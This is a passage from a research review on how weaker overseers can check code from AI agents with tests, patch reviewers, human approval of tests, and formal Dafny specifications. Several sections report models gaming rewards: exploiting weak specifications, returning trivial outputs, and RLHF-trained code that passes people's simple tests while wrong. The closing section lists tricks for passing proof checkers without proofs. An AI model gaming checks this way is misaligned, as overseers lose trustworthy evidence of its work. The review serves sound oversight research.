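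Writing requirements out as rules did not help when they were already clear. Haeri and Ghelichi repeated the experiment on 24 HumanEval problems, which come with precise descriptions and examples. Five models each wrote programs and tests for their own programs, producing 22 wrong programs in 360 attempts. Tests based on rules caught 13 of them, and tests without rules caught 14. Sonnet, Opus and Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash wrote only seven of the wrong programs, and their own tests caught none of these, with or without the rules. Seven cases can't establish much, but this is what we would expect if a model's tests repeat the misunderstanding in its code.

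Written rules therefore help when the coder left out something nobody had clearly asked for. A weaker overseer can be good at catching these omissions, because knowing what the software is for doesn't require the skill to write it. There is no evidence here that rules help a tester catch a subtle error in a difficult algorithm.

A tester that guesses at missing rules can also make the code worse. One task was to convert a number of seconds into text, leaving out any unit that is zero, so that 3,600 seconds becomes "1h". Without the rules, Sonnet wrote tests that required "1h 0m 0s". These tests correctly failed the wrong drafts, but none of the programs were correct after the coders revised them to pass. When Sonnet had the rules, all of the revised programs were correct. Using tests based on the same guess as a reward would train an agent to produce the wrong format.

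Having a model write the missing rules only partly solved this. When Sonnet listed the rules from the brief description alone, tests based on its list caught only 47% of the wrong drafts, because the list mostly restated the description. When Sonnet was told to focus on errors and edge cases, its tests caught all the wrong drafts but also rejected 33% of the correct ones. For example, one of its rules required a program for reading Roman numerals to reject lower-case letters, which the real rules allowed.

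The tester in these experiments never saw the code it was testing. Haeri and Ghelichi checked the effect of showing it the code, using 24 wrong drafts. Without the rules, the tester caught seven drafts when it couldn't see the code and none when it could, because it took whatever the program did as the intended behaviour. With the rules, it still caught all 24. This is a good reason for an overseer who is less capable than the agent and inclined to trust it to write the tests before reading the code.

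### Reviewing patches to real software

The studies so far used short programs, but Guo and colleagues studied patches for bugs in real projects. They used 411 records of agents' work whose final patches had been run against SWE-bench's official tests. Six models, from the 8-billion-parameter Llama-3.1 to GPT-4.1, reviewed the patches and could accept, reject or abstain. Guo and colleagues call these reviewers weak because they are older or smaller than GPT-5.4, the main agent, but say they didn't measure the difference in ability. Nearly half of the records belong to two sets that contain only correct patches and empty submissions, so the main results come from the other 213 records, which GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro produced.

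The reviewers did badly when they saw only the patch. Many of the faulty patches had left something out, and a missing check doesn't appear in a list of changes. Llama accepted nine out of nine such patches. A structured summary of the requirements and possible omissions helped reviewers catch more faults, but it also made them reject more good patches. GPT-4.1 caught 69% of the faulty patches in the main comparison and rejected 62% of the good ones.

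Guo and colleagues then told the reviewers how each patch had done on the official tests. These tests also determined which patches counted as correct, so the reviewers had been given the answer. On 122 GPT-5.4 patches set aside for evaluation, five of the six reviewers improved on both kinds of error, and two classified every patch correctly. One reviewer, a 72-billion-parameter model, still rejected 47% of the good patches. The result shows that a weak reviewer can use a decisive check when given one, but that a simple program would use it more reliably.

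A real overseer wouldn't have the official tests, so Guo and colleagues built a pipeline that works without them. It first rejects empty submissions and patches that introduce errors a code analyser can detect. A language model then writes a test from the issue and the patch. The pipeline keeps the test only if it fails on the old code because the required behaviour is missing. It accepts the patch if it passes this test and rejects it otherwise. Llama reviews any patch left without a usable test.

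On 121 of GPT-5.4's patches, the pipeline caught 76% of the faulty ones but also rejected 66% of the good ones. On 59 of Gemini's, the figures were 80% and 67%. If an agent earned a reward whenever the pipeline didn't reject its patch, J (the share of faulty patches rejected minus the share of good ones rejected) would be only about 0.10 for GPT-5.4's patches and 0.13 for Gemini's. Training might still work in theory, but it would be slow, and the agent could exploit the pipeline's many mistakes.

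The generated tests didn't cause most of these errors, because the pipeline rarely managed to use one. The automatic checks settled only 36 of the 121 cases, and about 15 of those were empty submissions. Llama reviewed the other 85 and made 19 of the pipeline's 21 rejections of good patches. The figures are therefore better evidence about how well an 8-billion-parameter model reads patches than about how well models write tests.

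The tests that the pipeline did use were not very informative. A patch that failed its generated test was faulty 82% of the time, and a patch that passed was correct only 30% of the time. Guo and colleagues conclude that a failure can support rejecting a patch but a pass can't show that it is correct. The case for trusting a failure is weaker than they suggest, because about 70% of the non-empty patches were faulty overall. Failing the test raised the chance of a fault by only about 12 points, and passing it barely changed that chance. These percentages come from roughly 20 patches, so they could easily be too pessimistic.

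Guo and colleagues examined a separate set of 32 patches to learn why the tests failed to help. They reran 18 failed tests in a more faithful copy of each project's environment, but none passed because the tests themselves were faulty, with some demanding too much and others too little. Hiding the patch from the test writer made the tests worse, the opposite of what Haeri and Ghelichi found with short functions. In a large project, the test writer may need to see the patch to know which functions to call, even though this makes copying the agent's mistake easier. A list of written requirements prevented that copying in Haeri and Ghelichi's experiment, but these bugs had no such list.

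## People specifying and testing code they did not write

A few written rules per function helped most of Haeri and Ghelichi's testers catch more wrong programs. In ordinary use, a person has to come up with those rules and may forget one, state one wrongly, or approve an incorrect rule that a model suggests.

### Approving tests instead of writing them

One way to spare people the work of writing tests is to have a model propose them and ask a person whether each one is right. Fakhoury, Naik and colleagues (2024), in *LLM-based Test-driven Interactive Code Generation*, describe a tool called TiCoder that does this. A language model first writes many programs and many tests from the person's request. TiCoder then runs every test on every program and gives each test a score:

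$$s = \frac{\min(n_{\text{pass}},\, n_{\text{fail}})}{\max(n_{\text{pass}},\, n_{\text{fail}})}.$$

Here $n_{\text{pass}}$ and $n_{\text{fail}}$ are the numbers of programs that pass and fail the test, leaving out any that crash. TiCoder asks the person about the highest-scoring test, the one that divides the programs most evenly, and discards the programs inconsistent with the answer.

With the eight leap-year programs from earlier, the test "2024 is a leap year" scores 1/6, because six programs pass and one fails. The test "1900 is a leap year" scores 3/4, so TiCoder would ask about 1900 first. If the person says no, TiCoder discards the three programs that check only for divisibility by 4. The method needs no reference solution, but it depends heavily on the person answering correctly. Someone who believes every fourth year is a leap year would say yes, and TiCoder would discard all three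 correct programs.

Fakhoury and colleagues tried this with 15 software engineers, researchers and PhD students, 11 of whom had used Python for more than five years. Each person did three short Python tasks, with a different kind of help on each. For each task, they had 15 minutes to find the one correct program among five. GPT-3.5 had written the four wrong ones.

| Help from TiCoder | Tasks done correctly | Average time | Reported workload (out of 100) |
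|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40% | 328 seconds | 45 |
| Two tests to approve or reject | 84% | 284 seconds | 28 |
| Two tests with the output left blank | 64% | 254 seconds | 30 |

Each percentage comes from only about 15 attempts, and the only statistically significant difference in accuracy is between 40% and 84%. Some of that gain would appear even if people guessed among the remaining programs, because those who judged the tests correctly had three or four left to compare instead of five.

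### Recognising a right answer

One of the three tasks was to find the smallest number missing from a sorted list, counting from 0. For the list 1, 2, 4, 6, the right answer is 0. Everyone who saw a test with 0 already filled in approved it, but half of those who had to supply the answer wrote 3.

The people who approved the test never saw a wrong answer, so someone who approved everything would have done just as well. Fakhoury and colleagues acknowledge that people might also have accepted a test with 3 as the expected output. The result is therefore weak evidence that recognising a right output is easier than producing one.

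Another task gives better evidence. The program had to accept only strings made of two groups of lower-case letters joined by an underscore, and a proposed test wrongly listed "Hello_world" as valid. Everyone asked to approve or reject that test rejected it, while one of the five people who had to supply the answer themselves got it wrong. The mistake was easy to spot, because the capital letter plainly breaks the rule.

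Fakhoury and colleagues also used answers from a reference solution to simulate a person who never makes mistakes. On the MBPP problems, GPT-4-32k's programs were right 67% of the time without help. Using one yes-or-no answer to choose among its programs raised this to 82%, and using one supplied output raised it to 85%. When the answers were always right, supplying outputs was more useful than answering yes or no, the reverse of the ranking in the human study.

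Which method is better probably depends on how much work it takes to confirm an answer. Fakhoury and colleagues mention that a user might be unable to work out the 100th prime number, which is 541, in a reasonable time. Most people could confirm that 541 is prime, but to confirm that it is the 100th they would have to count the 99 primes before it. Payroll calculations have the same problem. In such cases, showing a proposed answer saves no work and may tempt the person to approve it without checking.

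MBPP's problems are meant for beginners, and nearly all the participants could presumably have written these functions themselves, so they weren't weaker overseers. If experienced programmers sometimes give wrong outputs for beginners' problems, overseers will probably do so more often on harder ones.

### Training against the kind of tests people write

The wrong programs in the TiCoder study were ordinary mistakes by GPT-3.5. An agent trained against people's tests will make different mistakes, because training removes the ones those tests catch. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) measured how this affects people's judgment. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a model on people's opinions of its output or on an automatic imitation of those opinions.

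In a pilot study, the researchers found that people judging a program wrote an average of 2.4 tests for it, usually with simple inputs. The researchers then trained a 7-billion-parameter model with a reward that imitated this. The problems came from APPS, a collection of difficult programming problems with about 34 tests each, and a program earned the reward if it passed the two simplest tests for its problem. A test counted as simple if many of the programs the model wrote before this training passed it.

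Ten students of computer science or electronic engineering, all experienced in Python, judged programs from before and after training without knowing which were which. They had ten minutes per program, could write and run their own tests, and earned up to nine dollars for a correct verdict.

After the model was trained, the students approved its programs 14.3 percentage points more often, although the programs were hardly more likely to be correct. On problems that the model got wrong both before and after training, the share of wrong programs that students accepted rose from 29.6% to 47.9%. The students' overall error rate rose from 31.3% to 45.7%, close to the 50% expected from random guessing. They spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs and wrote slightly more tests, so laziness doesn't explain the extra errors.

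Before training, the model's wrong programs typically failed the first test a student wrote. After training, some passed all of the three to five tests a student wrote. One program passed four and left the student certain it was correct, but it passed only 26.8% of the tests in APPS. The trained model's wrong programs were also harder to read, with fewer helper functions and more complicated branching, so students had to rely more on their tests.

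Wen and colleagues suggest that the model may have learned to predict and exploit people's tests. A simpler explanation is that it learned to handle simple inputs, which were the ones the students tried. The model had no access to the students' tests and was not rewarded for convincing anyone. Either behavior would have the same effect on an overseer.

In another experiment, the researchers rewarded the model only when its program passed all of a problem's tests. Its programs became more accurate, and the rate at which students accepted wrong programs rose much less than it had with the two-test reward. The two-test reward therefore seems to have caused most of the damage, rather than reinforcement learning in general.

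This result is compatible with Zhang's finding that false positives stayed a roughly constant share of rewarded programs. Zhang looked only at programs that passed the tests, but the students also judged programs that failed them. Training makes obviously broken programs rarer, so a larger share of the remaining wrong programs can pass simple tests.

The students in this experiment judged the trained model's programs but did not write the tests that trained it. The reward was a reasonable imitation of their judgment, since it correlated with their verdicts almost as closely as their verdicts correlated with each other (0.59 versus 0.63). But a real overseer who saw bad programs passing could add harder tests during training, which the experiment did not allow.

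Wen and colleagues also didn't measure whether the students could have solved the problems themselves. The model had 7 billion parameters and is very weak by current standards, so the ten-minute limit may have mattered more than any lack of skill. A stronger agent might make fewer mistakes, or mistakes that are harder to find.

Reading the model's internal activity did not help either. The researchers tried a method that had worked almost perfectly on a model deliberately trained to write flawed programs when it saw a trigger. On their own model, the method was barely better than chance at identifying which programs were wrong.

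### Judging whether a formal specification is enough

An overseer who uses a formal specification doesn't have to think of difficult inputs, but must know whether the specification rules out everything they want to avoid. *STL: Surprisingly Tricky Logic* (Siu, Leahy and Mann, 2023) tested how well people can judge this.

Each specification in the experiment limited how a team could move in a simple game of capture the flag. The specifications used signal temporal logic, a notation for stating what must be true and when. For example, $G_{[470,491]}(z < 1.69)$ means that $z$ must stay below 1.69 from time 470 to time 491. The 62 participants had to decide whether every set of moves that a specification allowed would win. A specification that allowed any losing set of moves was weak.

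Participants chose between three answers: the specification guaranteed a win, it allowed a loss, or no set of moves could satisfy it. They were right 45% of the time on average. Half of the specifications guaranteed a win, so always giving that answer would have scored about 50%. Participants leaned towards that answer, and were usually right about specifications that guaranteed a win and usually wrong about those that allowed a loss.

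Most participants came from the general public, but 13 were familiar with formal methods, mathematical techniques for specifying and proving what systems do. People with more of this experience scored somewhat better, though the relationship was weak. The 13 were just as confident when they were wrong as when they were right, so an overseer can't safely rely on an expert's confidence to decide which specifications need a second look.

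Translating the formulas into English did not significantly improve accuracy, although participants preferred the English versions, so the unfamiliar symbols were not the only difficulty. Participants also had to consider every possible set of moves, and Siu and colleagues suspect that many stopped after finding one that won.

A follow-up, *STL: Still Tricky Logic* (Hurley, Paleja and colleagues, 2024), tried to prevent this by having some participants draw example paths. They had to draw three winning paths before saying that a specification guaranteed a win, or one losing path before saying that it didn't. Participants now chose between two answers, so guessing would score 50%. Those who drew paths scored 66%, or 67% if the software also told them whether their paths satisfied the specification. Those who drew none scored 62%.

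These differences were not statistically significant, but with only about 15 people per group in the analysis, the experiment could easily have missed a benefit of ten points. The exercise was also flawed because three winning paths are weak evidence that a specification rules out a loss, while one losing path proves that it allows one. Someone who already believed a specification was good enough could draw three wins without ever looking for a loss.

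Software could do that search instead and show the person a losing path. The person would then only have to recognise a loss, which is closer to what TiCoder's users do. This was not tried in either experiment, but there is some indirect support. Siu and colleagues reanalysed an earlier study in which people judged whether one particular sequence of events satisfied a formula, and they were right more often. The comparison is loose, because the people in the earlier study had studied this kind of logic and had only two answers to choose from.

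### Misreading "until"

That earlier study, *Little Tricky Logic* (Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues, 2022), began after two of the researchers attended a talk in which the speaker introduced linear temporal logic, a related notation, and made a mistake that nobody in the audience pointed out. The team then surveyed 29 researchers who had used the notation before and students in three successive years of a university logic course.

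Participants translated formulas into English and English into formulas. They made the most mistakes when writing formulas, which is what an overseer would have to do. The researchers made errors similar to the students'. Translating formulas into English was easier, but people still made mistakes, which matters because an overseer can have a model write the formula and then check what it means.

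*Eventually, Understanding* (Prasad, Greenman and colleagues, 2026) describes two ways to read "x until y". In one, x holds up to the moment y begins and may continue afterwards. In the other, x must stop when y begins. The formula has the first meaning, but in everyday English people often intend the second.

Suppose an overseer wants a program that runs a pump until a tank is full, and writes the formula "pump on until tank full". A program that fills the tank and leaves the pump running satisfies the formula but floods the room. A proof checker would correctly accept it, and the agent that wrote it would earn the full reward. To prevent this, the overseer has to add a requirement that the pump be off whenever the tank is full.

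The formula can also be too strict, because it requires the tank to fill eventually. If the tank leaks as fast as the pump fills it, a program that keeps the pump running does what the overseer asked in English but violates the formula. If leaks are possible, no program can guarantee that the tank fills, so even a good program would have no valid proof and earn no reward.

An overseer who can't write the control software can still catch both mistakes if someone shows them what happens after the tank fills and when it leaks. Rereading the formula is less likely to help someone who has misunderstood "until", because they will probably misread it the same way.

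### Dividing a program into parts

The students in Wen and colleagues' experiment had trouble partly because the trained model's programs were hard to read. *Learning Task Decomposition to Assist Humans in Competitive Programming* (2024), by some of the same researchers, describes training a model to divide a solution into parts that people can work with more easily. Earlier methods divided programs by a fixed rule, such as every few lines, or imitated examples written by researchers. The new model is trained for "assistive value", the researchers' measure of whether and how quickly people can repair a solution.

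Repair is a better training target than approval because a model rewarded for approval could learn to make wrong programs look convincing, as in the experiment with the students. A successful repair requires a working program, and anyone with trusted tests can check whether the program works. A developer could train a model for repair on problems that have such tests and then use it on problems that don't, provided that what it learned carries over.

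Checking a program part by part can also miss mistakes. Two parts can each look right but be inconsistent, for example if only one of them counts the last day of a booking. A missing requirement doesn't appear in any part, so a reader without the expertise of METR's maintainers might understand every part and still not notice the omission.

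## Formal specifications as the reward

An overseer who rewards an agent with tests has to know the right output for each test input. With a formal specification, the overseer doesn't have to work out any outputs. They state once what makes an output right, and a proof checker tries to prove that the agent's program meets that condition for every permitted input. However, people often misread formal statements, so the overseer may reward something other than what they meant.

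### How a proof checker replaces test runs

Much of the research uses Dafny, a programming language with a built-in proof checker. *From Natural Language to Verified Code* (Erfan, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) explains how it works. Whoever sets the task writes a precondition, which states what inputs are permitted, and a postcondition, which states what must be true of the output. The agent writes the program. Dafny turns the program and the specification into logical formulas, and an automatic solver called Z3 tries to prove that the program meets the postcondition for every permitted input. Dafny also requires a proof that the program finishes. The reward can be 1 if both proofs succeed and 0 otherwise.

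The agent has to help the solver with loops by adding a loop invariant, a statement that is true before every pass through the loop. For example, a program might find the largest number in a list by going through the list and remembering the largest number so far. To help prove that the result is at least as large as every item, the agent adds the invariant that the remembered number is at least as large as every item checked so far. The solver proves that this is true at the start and that each pass keeps it true. When the loop ends, the program has checked every item, so the postcondition follows.

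A wrong hint can't make a wrong program pass, because Dafny has to prove the hint too. But a correct program with too few hints gets no reward, so false negatives are common. *A Benchmark for Vericoding* (Bursuc, Ehrenborg et al., 2025) gave nine models specifications in three languages and asked for code with a proof. The models usually had five attempts per task and saw the checker's error messages. The share of tasks that at least one model solved was 82% in Dafny, 44% in Verus (which checks Rust programs) and 27% in Lean (which many mathematicians use for proofs). The models wrote code easily but had more trouble with the proofs.

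Models have since improved, and they were already improving fast. On an older set of Dafny programs that lacked only the proof hints, the best model's success rate rose from 68% in June 2024 to 89% in Bursuc and colleagues' tests.

### Specifying a sorted list

Suppose an overseer wants a program that sorts a list of whole numbers. The obvious postcondition is that the output $r$ is in order: $r[i] \le r[j]$ whenever position $i$ comes before position $j$. A program that always returns an empty list satisfies this with a trivial proof, while the proof for a real sorting program needs loop invariants.

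This difference in difficulty affects training. Suppose that in a group of eight attempts, six are correct sorting programs with incomplete proofs and two just return an empty list. Dafny accepts only the two that return an empty list. With GRPO, those two score 0.75 above the group average and the six correct programs score 0.25 below it, so the agent learns to stop trying to sort.

The overseer might try several repairs before finding one that works. For the input 2, 1, 1, where the right output is 1, 1, 2, each of these specifications except the last still allows a wrong output:

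| What the specification requires | A wrong output it allows |
|---|---|
| The output is in order | An empty list |
| It also has the same length as the input | 0, 0, 0 |
| Every item in it also appears in the input | 1, 1, 1 |
| Every item in the input also appears in it | 1, 2, 2 |
| The output is in order and is a rearrangement of the input | None |

Each row up to the fourth adds a requirement to the ones above it. The last row replaces them with the requirement that every value appear the same number of times in the output as in the input. For whole numbers, this leaves one possible output for each input list.

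A proof that a program meets the last specification covers lists of every length, including ones that nobody would think to test. But the specification doesn't limit running time, so a program that tries every possible order until it finds a sorted one also satisfies it, even though a list of 20 different numbers has about 2.4 billion billion orders.

The precondition needs the same care. If the overseer permits only lists without repeated items, the proof doesn't cover lists with repeats. If the overseer accidentally writes a precondition that no list can satisfy, such as requiring fewer than five items and more than ten, every program passes.

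Erfan and colleagues had models write both the program and its specification, so a model could satisfy the checker by writing a specification that required very little. To catch this, the researchers also ran the programs on test cases from uDebug, a website where competitive programmers look up accepted outputs. This works for well-known puzzles, but it again requires a trusted source of answers.

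### Searching for a second answer

Software can find some weak specifications without any information about what the author intended. *DafnyCert* (Silva, Amaral and colleagues, 2026) calls a specification weak if two programs that both satisfy it can return different outputs for the same permitted input. Let $A_S(x)$ be the set of outputs that specification $S$ allows for input $x$. The specification is strong if $A_S(x)$ contains exactly one output for every permitted input. These definitions cover only programs that always return the same output for the same input.

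Their tool, DafnyCert, produces a certificate for each verdict that anyone can recheck with Dafny. To certify that a specification is strong, it writes a short program that calls the original program twice with the same input and asserts that the two results are equal. When Dafny checks a call, it uses only the called program's specification, not its code. If Dafny can prove that the results are equal, the specification alone must determine the result.

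A certificate of weakness contains a second program that satisfies the specification and an input on which its output differs from the original's. DafnyCert looks for one by making small changes to the original program, keeping the versions that Dafny still accepts, and running them on up to 200 inputs. One task was to find how many rungs to add to a ladder so that no step is too large. The specification required only that the answer not be negative. For a ladder with a single rung at height 463 and a maximum step of 1, the original program returned 462. DafnyCert changed the program to always return 0, and Dafny still accepted it.

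Silva and colleagues applied this to 3,910 Dafny programs from two existing benchmarks. DafnyCert certified 91% of them automatically, and a coding agent completed nearly all the rest for about $90. Of the specifications, 3,323 were weak and 587 were strong. In a sample of 431 weak ones, DafnyCert could expose 69% just by replacing the whole program with one that returns a default value.

In one of the benchmarks, people had judged whether each specification captured its task. Of the 185 they approved, 19 (10%) were weak by Silva and colleagues' definition. The programs were short and the tasks simple, so people would probably miss more weak specifications on harder tasks.

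Some tasks rightly allow several outputs. If two delivery routes are equally short, a program that finds the shortest route may return either, and DafnyCert would classify the correct specification as weak. An overseer who then added a rule to force a single answer would reject correct programs. A specification that allows only one output can also be wrong. For a program that identifies leap years, "return yes exactly when the year is divisible by 4" allows only one answer for each year, but the answer for 1900 is incorrect. Silva and colleagues found a specification that allowed only one output but described a different task from the intended one.

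A certificate of weakness is therefore best shown to the overseer, who can judge whether the behavior it reveals is wrong. Someone who couldn't write the ladder program could still see that 0 is the wrong answer for a ladder whose only rung is at height 463. A similar search might have helped the people judging capture-the-flag specifications. The overseer doesn't need a reference solution, because DafnyCert can start from any program that satisfies the specification, including the agent's own. If the agent also finds the second program, the overseer doesn't have to trust it, because Dafny checks that program.

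Silva and colleagues didn't test the certificates on people. Their programs were self-contained puzzles, and they expect larger industrial programs to be harder to handle.

### Training a coding agent on weak specifications

Tan trained openly available models to write Dafny programs, using the checker's verdict as the reward (*Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference*, 2026). The tasks came from APPS, a set of programming problems that Wen and colleagues also used. The average reward rose from 2.2% to 58.1%, but Tan then found that the models were exploiting weak specifications instead of solving the intended problems.

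Tan removed the tasks with weak or exploitable specifications and trained again, this time letting the model see the checker's errors and revise its program. The pass rate on the filtered tasks rose from 9.7% to 31.1%. Because both the tasks and the training method changed, comparing the two results can't establish how much of the first gain came from exploiting the specifications. Still, the results show that a rising reward from a proof checker is poor evidence that an agent is getting better at the intended tasks, even though every accepted proof is valid.

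Weak specifications could do more damage than loose tests. Training works only if the reward accepts a larger share of correct programs than of wrong ones (a positive J, in Rad and colleagues' notation). A test suite accepts most correct programs, so it can accept quite a few wrong ones and still be useful. But if the agent can prove only 5% of its correct programs, training will make it worse on any task where more than 5% of its wrong programs pass. This danger should shrink as agents get better at writing proofs, provided they are still trying to solve the real problem by then.

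Models also exploit weak specifications without being trained to. Bursuc and colleagues inspected five successful solutions for each combination of language and task source, and found that models sometimes gave trivial solutions to Dafny tasks with weak specifications. Across the three languages, about 9% of the specifications for successful solutions were too weak and another 15% were poor translations of the original task, so in roughly a quarter of the successes the model had proved something other than what the original author wanted.

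That share is probably higher than the share of faulty specifications among all the tasks, since weak specifications are easier to satisfy. But it is the more relevant number, because training rewards successes. Models had translated many of the specifications from other languages or from English, and another model had checked the translations.

### Whether specifying is harder than coding

Verina and CLEVER are benchmarks of Lean programming tasks in which a model must write a specification from an English description and also write the code and the proof. They are therefore well suited to comparing these three skills in the same model.

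Bursuc and colleagues gave the models the specifications for these tasks and tested only coding and proving. At least one of the nine models succeeded on 25% of the 189 Verina tasks and 8% of the 161 CLEVER tasks, counting each task as solved if any model solved it. The Verina figure rose to 87% when they translated the tasks into Dafny, where an automated solver does more of the proof. Some of the translated specifications may have been weaker, but the size of the difference suggests that most failures in Lean came from proving the code rather than writing it. Tan later built a system that breaks each proof into smaller parts, and it solved 7 of 42 previously unsolved Verina tasks.

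VeriEquivBench, the other benchmark that Silva and colleagues checked, provides evidence about how well models write specifications. A language model translated programming puzzles into specifications that were meant to be strong. Among the files that contained a single program, 252 of the 359 specifications labelled strong (70%) were weak. The true failure rate could be lower, because Silva and colleagues could include only programs that Dafny had accepted, and Dafny is more likely to accept a program if its specification is weak. Even so, a specification that leaves the answer open is a basic failure on a puzzle with one right answer, and models can usually write the code for such puzzles easily.

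Specifications also seem slow for people to write. *Re:Form* (Yan, Che and colleagues, 2025) cites a case in which two computer scientists needed about 220 hours to write formal specifications for 50 beginners' programs. That is more than four hours per program, while a competent programmer could write most beginners' programs in minutes.

These results suggest that specifying is often harder than coding, at least for simple programs. However, they come from different models and tasks, and none covers the hard programs for which an overseer would most need a specification. For those programs, specifying could be easier relative to coding. For example, the specification "the output is a rearrangement of the input, in order" is the same for a program that sorts ten items as for one that uses a thousand machines to sort ten trillion.

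### Rewarding specifications that match a standard

If overseers find specifications hard to write, a model could be trained to write them. Yan and colleagues tried this with models of 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. Each model received a working Dafny program and had to add a specification and any hints needed for the proof.

When the researchers rewarded the models only for passing the checker, more of the specifications passed but their quality fell. The models left out requirements they couldn't prove and wrote trivial ones instead. Passing the checker shows that the program satisfies the specification, but any program satisfies a specification that requires nothing.

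Yan and colleagues therefore added a reward for specifications at least as strong as a reference specification, which Claude 3.5 Sonnet had written. Dafny checks two conditions. The new precondition must permit every input that the reference permits:

$$\text{Pre}_{\text{ref}} \Rightarrow \text{Pre}_{\text{new}}.$$

For those inputs, the new postcondition must also guarantee everything that the reference guarantees:

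$$\text{Pre}_{\text{ref}} \Rightarrow (\text{Post}_{\text{new}} \Rightarrow \text{Post}_{\text{ref}}).$$

If the reference specification for a sorting program required the output to be in order and to have the same length as the input, a model would earn nothing for a specification that required only "in order". It would earn the full reward for the stronger "in order and a rearrangement of the input", but it would earn the same reward for matching the reference. The model therefore has no incentive to write a specification stronger than the reference, only to avoid writing a weaker one.

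Even so, in about 8% of cases, at least one of 128 attempts by the trained 3-billion-parameter model contained a meaningful new requirement. On 300 harder programs, training with this reward increased the share of the 14-billion-parameter model's specifications that passed the checker from 8.3% to 14.0%, and the share that were also at least as strong as the reference from 4.7% to 7.7%.

Claude, which had written the training standard, passed the checker on only 2.7% of the same harder programs. But the standard was better than Claude could reliably produce in one attempt, because Claude had up to ten rounds of error messages to fix each training example and the researchers kept only those that passed. The result is therefore not simply a case of a weaker author training a stronger model. The comparison also measures skill at Dafny, a rare language, and doesn't show that the small model was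 better at understanding what programs should do.

### Rewarding specifications that reject wrong outputs

*SpecRL* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) replaced the reference specification with a list of outputs that a good specification should reject. To build the list, a language model proposes inputs for a working program. The system runs the program to get the real outputs, and the model then proposes wrong outputs that a weak specification might allow.

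A program returns the largest number in a list, or −1 if the list is empty. For the list 3, 1, 4, 1, 5, the correct output is 5, and three wrong outputs are 3, 14 (the sum) and 100. A fourth wrong output is 99 for an empty list. A specification that permits only non-empty lists and requires the output to be at least as large as every item rejects the 3 but allows 14 and 100. It doesn't cover empty lists, so it rejects only one of the four wrong outputs. If the specification also permits empty lists and requires the output for a non-empty list to be one of its items, it rejects three of the four and allows only the 99.

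A specification gets half of the reward for being usable Dafny code that passes the checker, and up to another half depending on the share of wrong outputs it rejects. The first specification would get 0.625 and the second 0.875. Unlike Re:Form's reward, this reward keeps rising as the specification improves.

Huang and colleagues give an example in which this mattered. A program had to report whether a list contained an item with a given name. The reference specification required only that a matching item existed whenever the program answered yes, so a program that always answered no would satisfy it. This specification rejected two of eight wrong outputs. A model trained with a reward like Re:Form's added a requirement to answer yes if the first item matched. The resulting specification was stronger than the reference and earned the full reward, but it rejected only five of the eight. The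 model trained with SpecRL wrote a specification that required the program to answer yes exactly when any item matched, and this specification rejected all eight.

The average gains were smaller. On 232 harder programs, a 7-billion-parameter model's specifications rejected 18% of wrong outputs both before reinforcement learning and after training with the Re:Form-style reward, and 24% after training with SpecRL. The SpecRL model passed the checker in 10% of its attempts. GPT-5.1, without special training, passed in 11%, and its specifications rejected 20% of the wrong outputs. None of these models could reliably specify programs of this difficulty, even when given working code.

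A model can't earn SpecRL's reward by writing a specification that rejects everything, because the real program still has to satisfy the specification. When Huang and colleagues removed the requirement to pass the checker from a smaller model's reward, its specifications rejected 29% of wrong outputs instead of 22%, but they passed the checker even less often than before reinforcement learning.

### What both training methods need

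Both methods start from an existing program and treat its behaviour as correct. Suppose the program is the leap-year function that checks only for divisibility by 4. SpecRL would run it on 1900, record "leap year" as the real output, and reward specifications for rejecting the correct answer, "not a leap year". A specification with the full leap-year rule would fail the checker because the program doesn't follow that rule. Re:Form would have the same problem, since its reference specifications also had to match the program.

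An overseer can't directly use either method to specify code that doesn't exist yet. Starting from code the agent has already written would produce a specification that approves whatever the agent did. Both experiments also relied on larger models. Claude wrote Re:Form's standard, and DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-5.1 helped create SpecRL's wrong outputs.

But a model trained by either method could still help a weaker overseer, and SpecRL's scoring idea doesn't require a program. An overseer could collect some outputs known to be right and others known to be wrong, then keep only the proposed specifications that accept the right outputs and reject the wrong ones. Silva and colleagues mention one benchmark, Verus-SpecGym, that scores specifications against human-written test cases.

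This method still requires the overseer to know some right answers, but a few may be enough. If a model proposes both "divisible by 4" and the full leap-year rule, knowing that 1900 was not a leap year is enough to eliminate the first. The checker can then apply the remaining specification to every year, whereas an ordinary test based on the same answer would cover only 1900. The method fails if none of the proposed specifications is right, or if the overseer's examples don't distinguish the right one from the others.

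### Faults in specifications written by experts

Formally verified systems are usually the work of specialists who spend months or years on a project, and their specifications still contain mistakes. Silva and colleagues summarise a 2017 study by Pedro Fonseca and colleagues, who found faults in the specifications of three verified distributed systems (programs that run across several computers).

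One of the systems, IronFleet, is written in Dafny. If someone sends a request and gets no reply, they may send it again, and the system should carry it out only once, or it might make the same bank transfer twice. IronFleet's code handled repeated requests correctly, but its specification didn't require it to. Fonseca and colleagues disabled that part of the code with a small change, and the faulty system still passed the checker.

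A later project, IronSpec, used specification testing and other methods to find ten specification bugs in six verified Dafny systems. Each bug allowed an incorrect program to pass the checker. Even CompCert, a well-known verified compiler, had a fault of this kind in its description of a processor, which didn't limit the size of one part of an instruction.

The people who wrote these specifications weren't weaker overseers, since they or their colleagues had also written the programs. That may be why some of the gaps did little harm. IronFleet's programmers knew that a request should be carried out only once, so they wrote code to ensure it, though the proofs didn't require it. An agent rewarded for satisfying the same specification would have a reason to leave that code out, because the program would be shorter and probably easier to verify without it.

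Experts can also take a long time to state precisely what they want to prove. Tan describes how a team of experts checking a result by the mathematician Peter Scholze needed a month just to state one important theorem in Lean. They already understood the theorem, whereas a weaker overseer wouldn't have that understanding of a program they couldn't write.

### Loopholes in the checker

An agent can sometimes pass a proof checker without proving anything, just as it can pass tests by tampering with them. Proof languages let people mark a statement as assumed so that they can work on one part of a proof and return to the rest later. If an agent marks the final result as assumed, the checker may accept it without a proof. The agent might also replace the specification with one that requires nothing, or turn off checking for part of the file.

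The defences are simple. Bursuc and colleagues scanned each submission for known ways around the checker and prevented models from changing the specification. Huang and colleagues gave no reward to any submission that used an assumption or altered the original program. DafnyCert checks character by character that every part of the file that should be unchanged matches the original.

A weaker overseer can copy these defences from specialists, because the rules don't depend on what the program is for. But the lists may miss tricks that a stronger agent could find. Bursuc and colleagues based theirs partly on tricks that models had used in their experiments. They also guarded against a trick that no model tried, which was to use comment markers to hide the specification from the checker.

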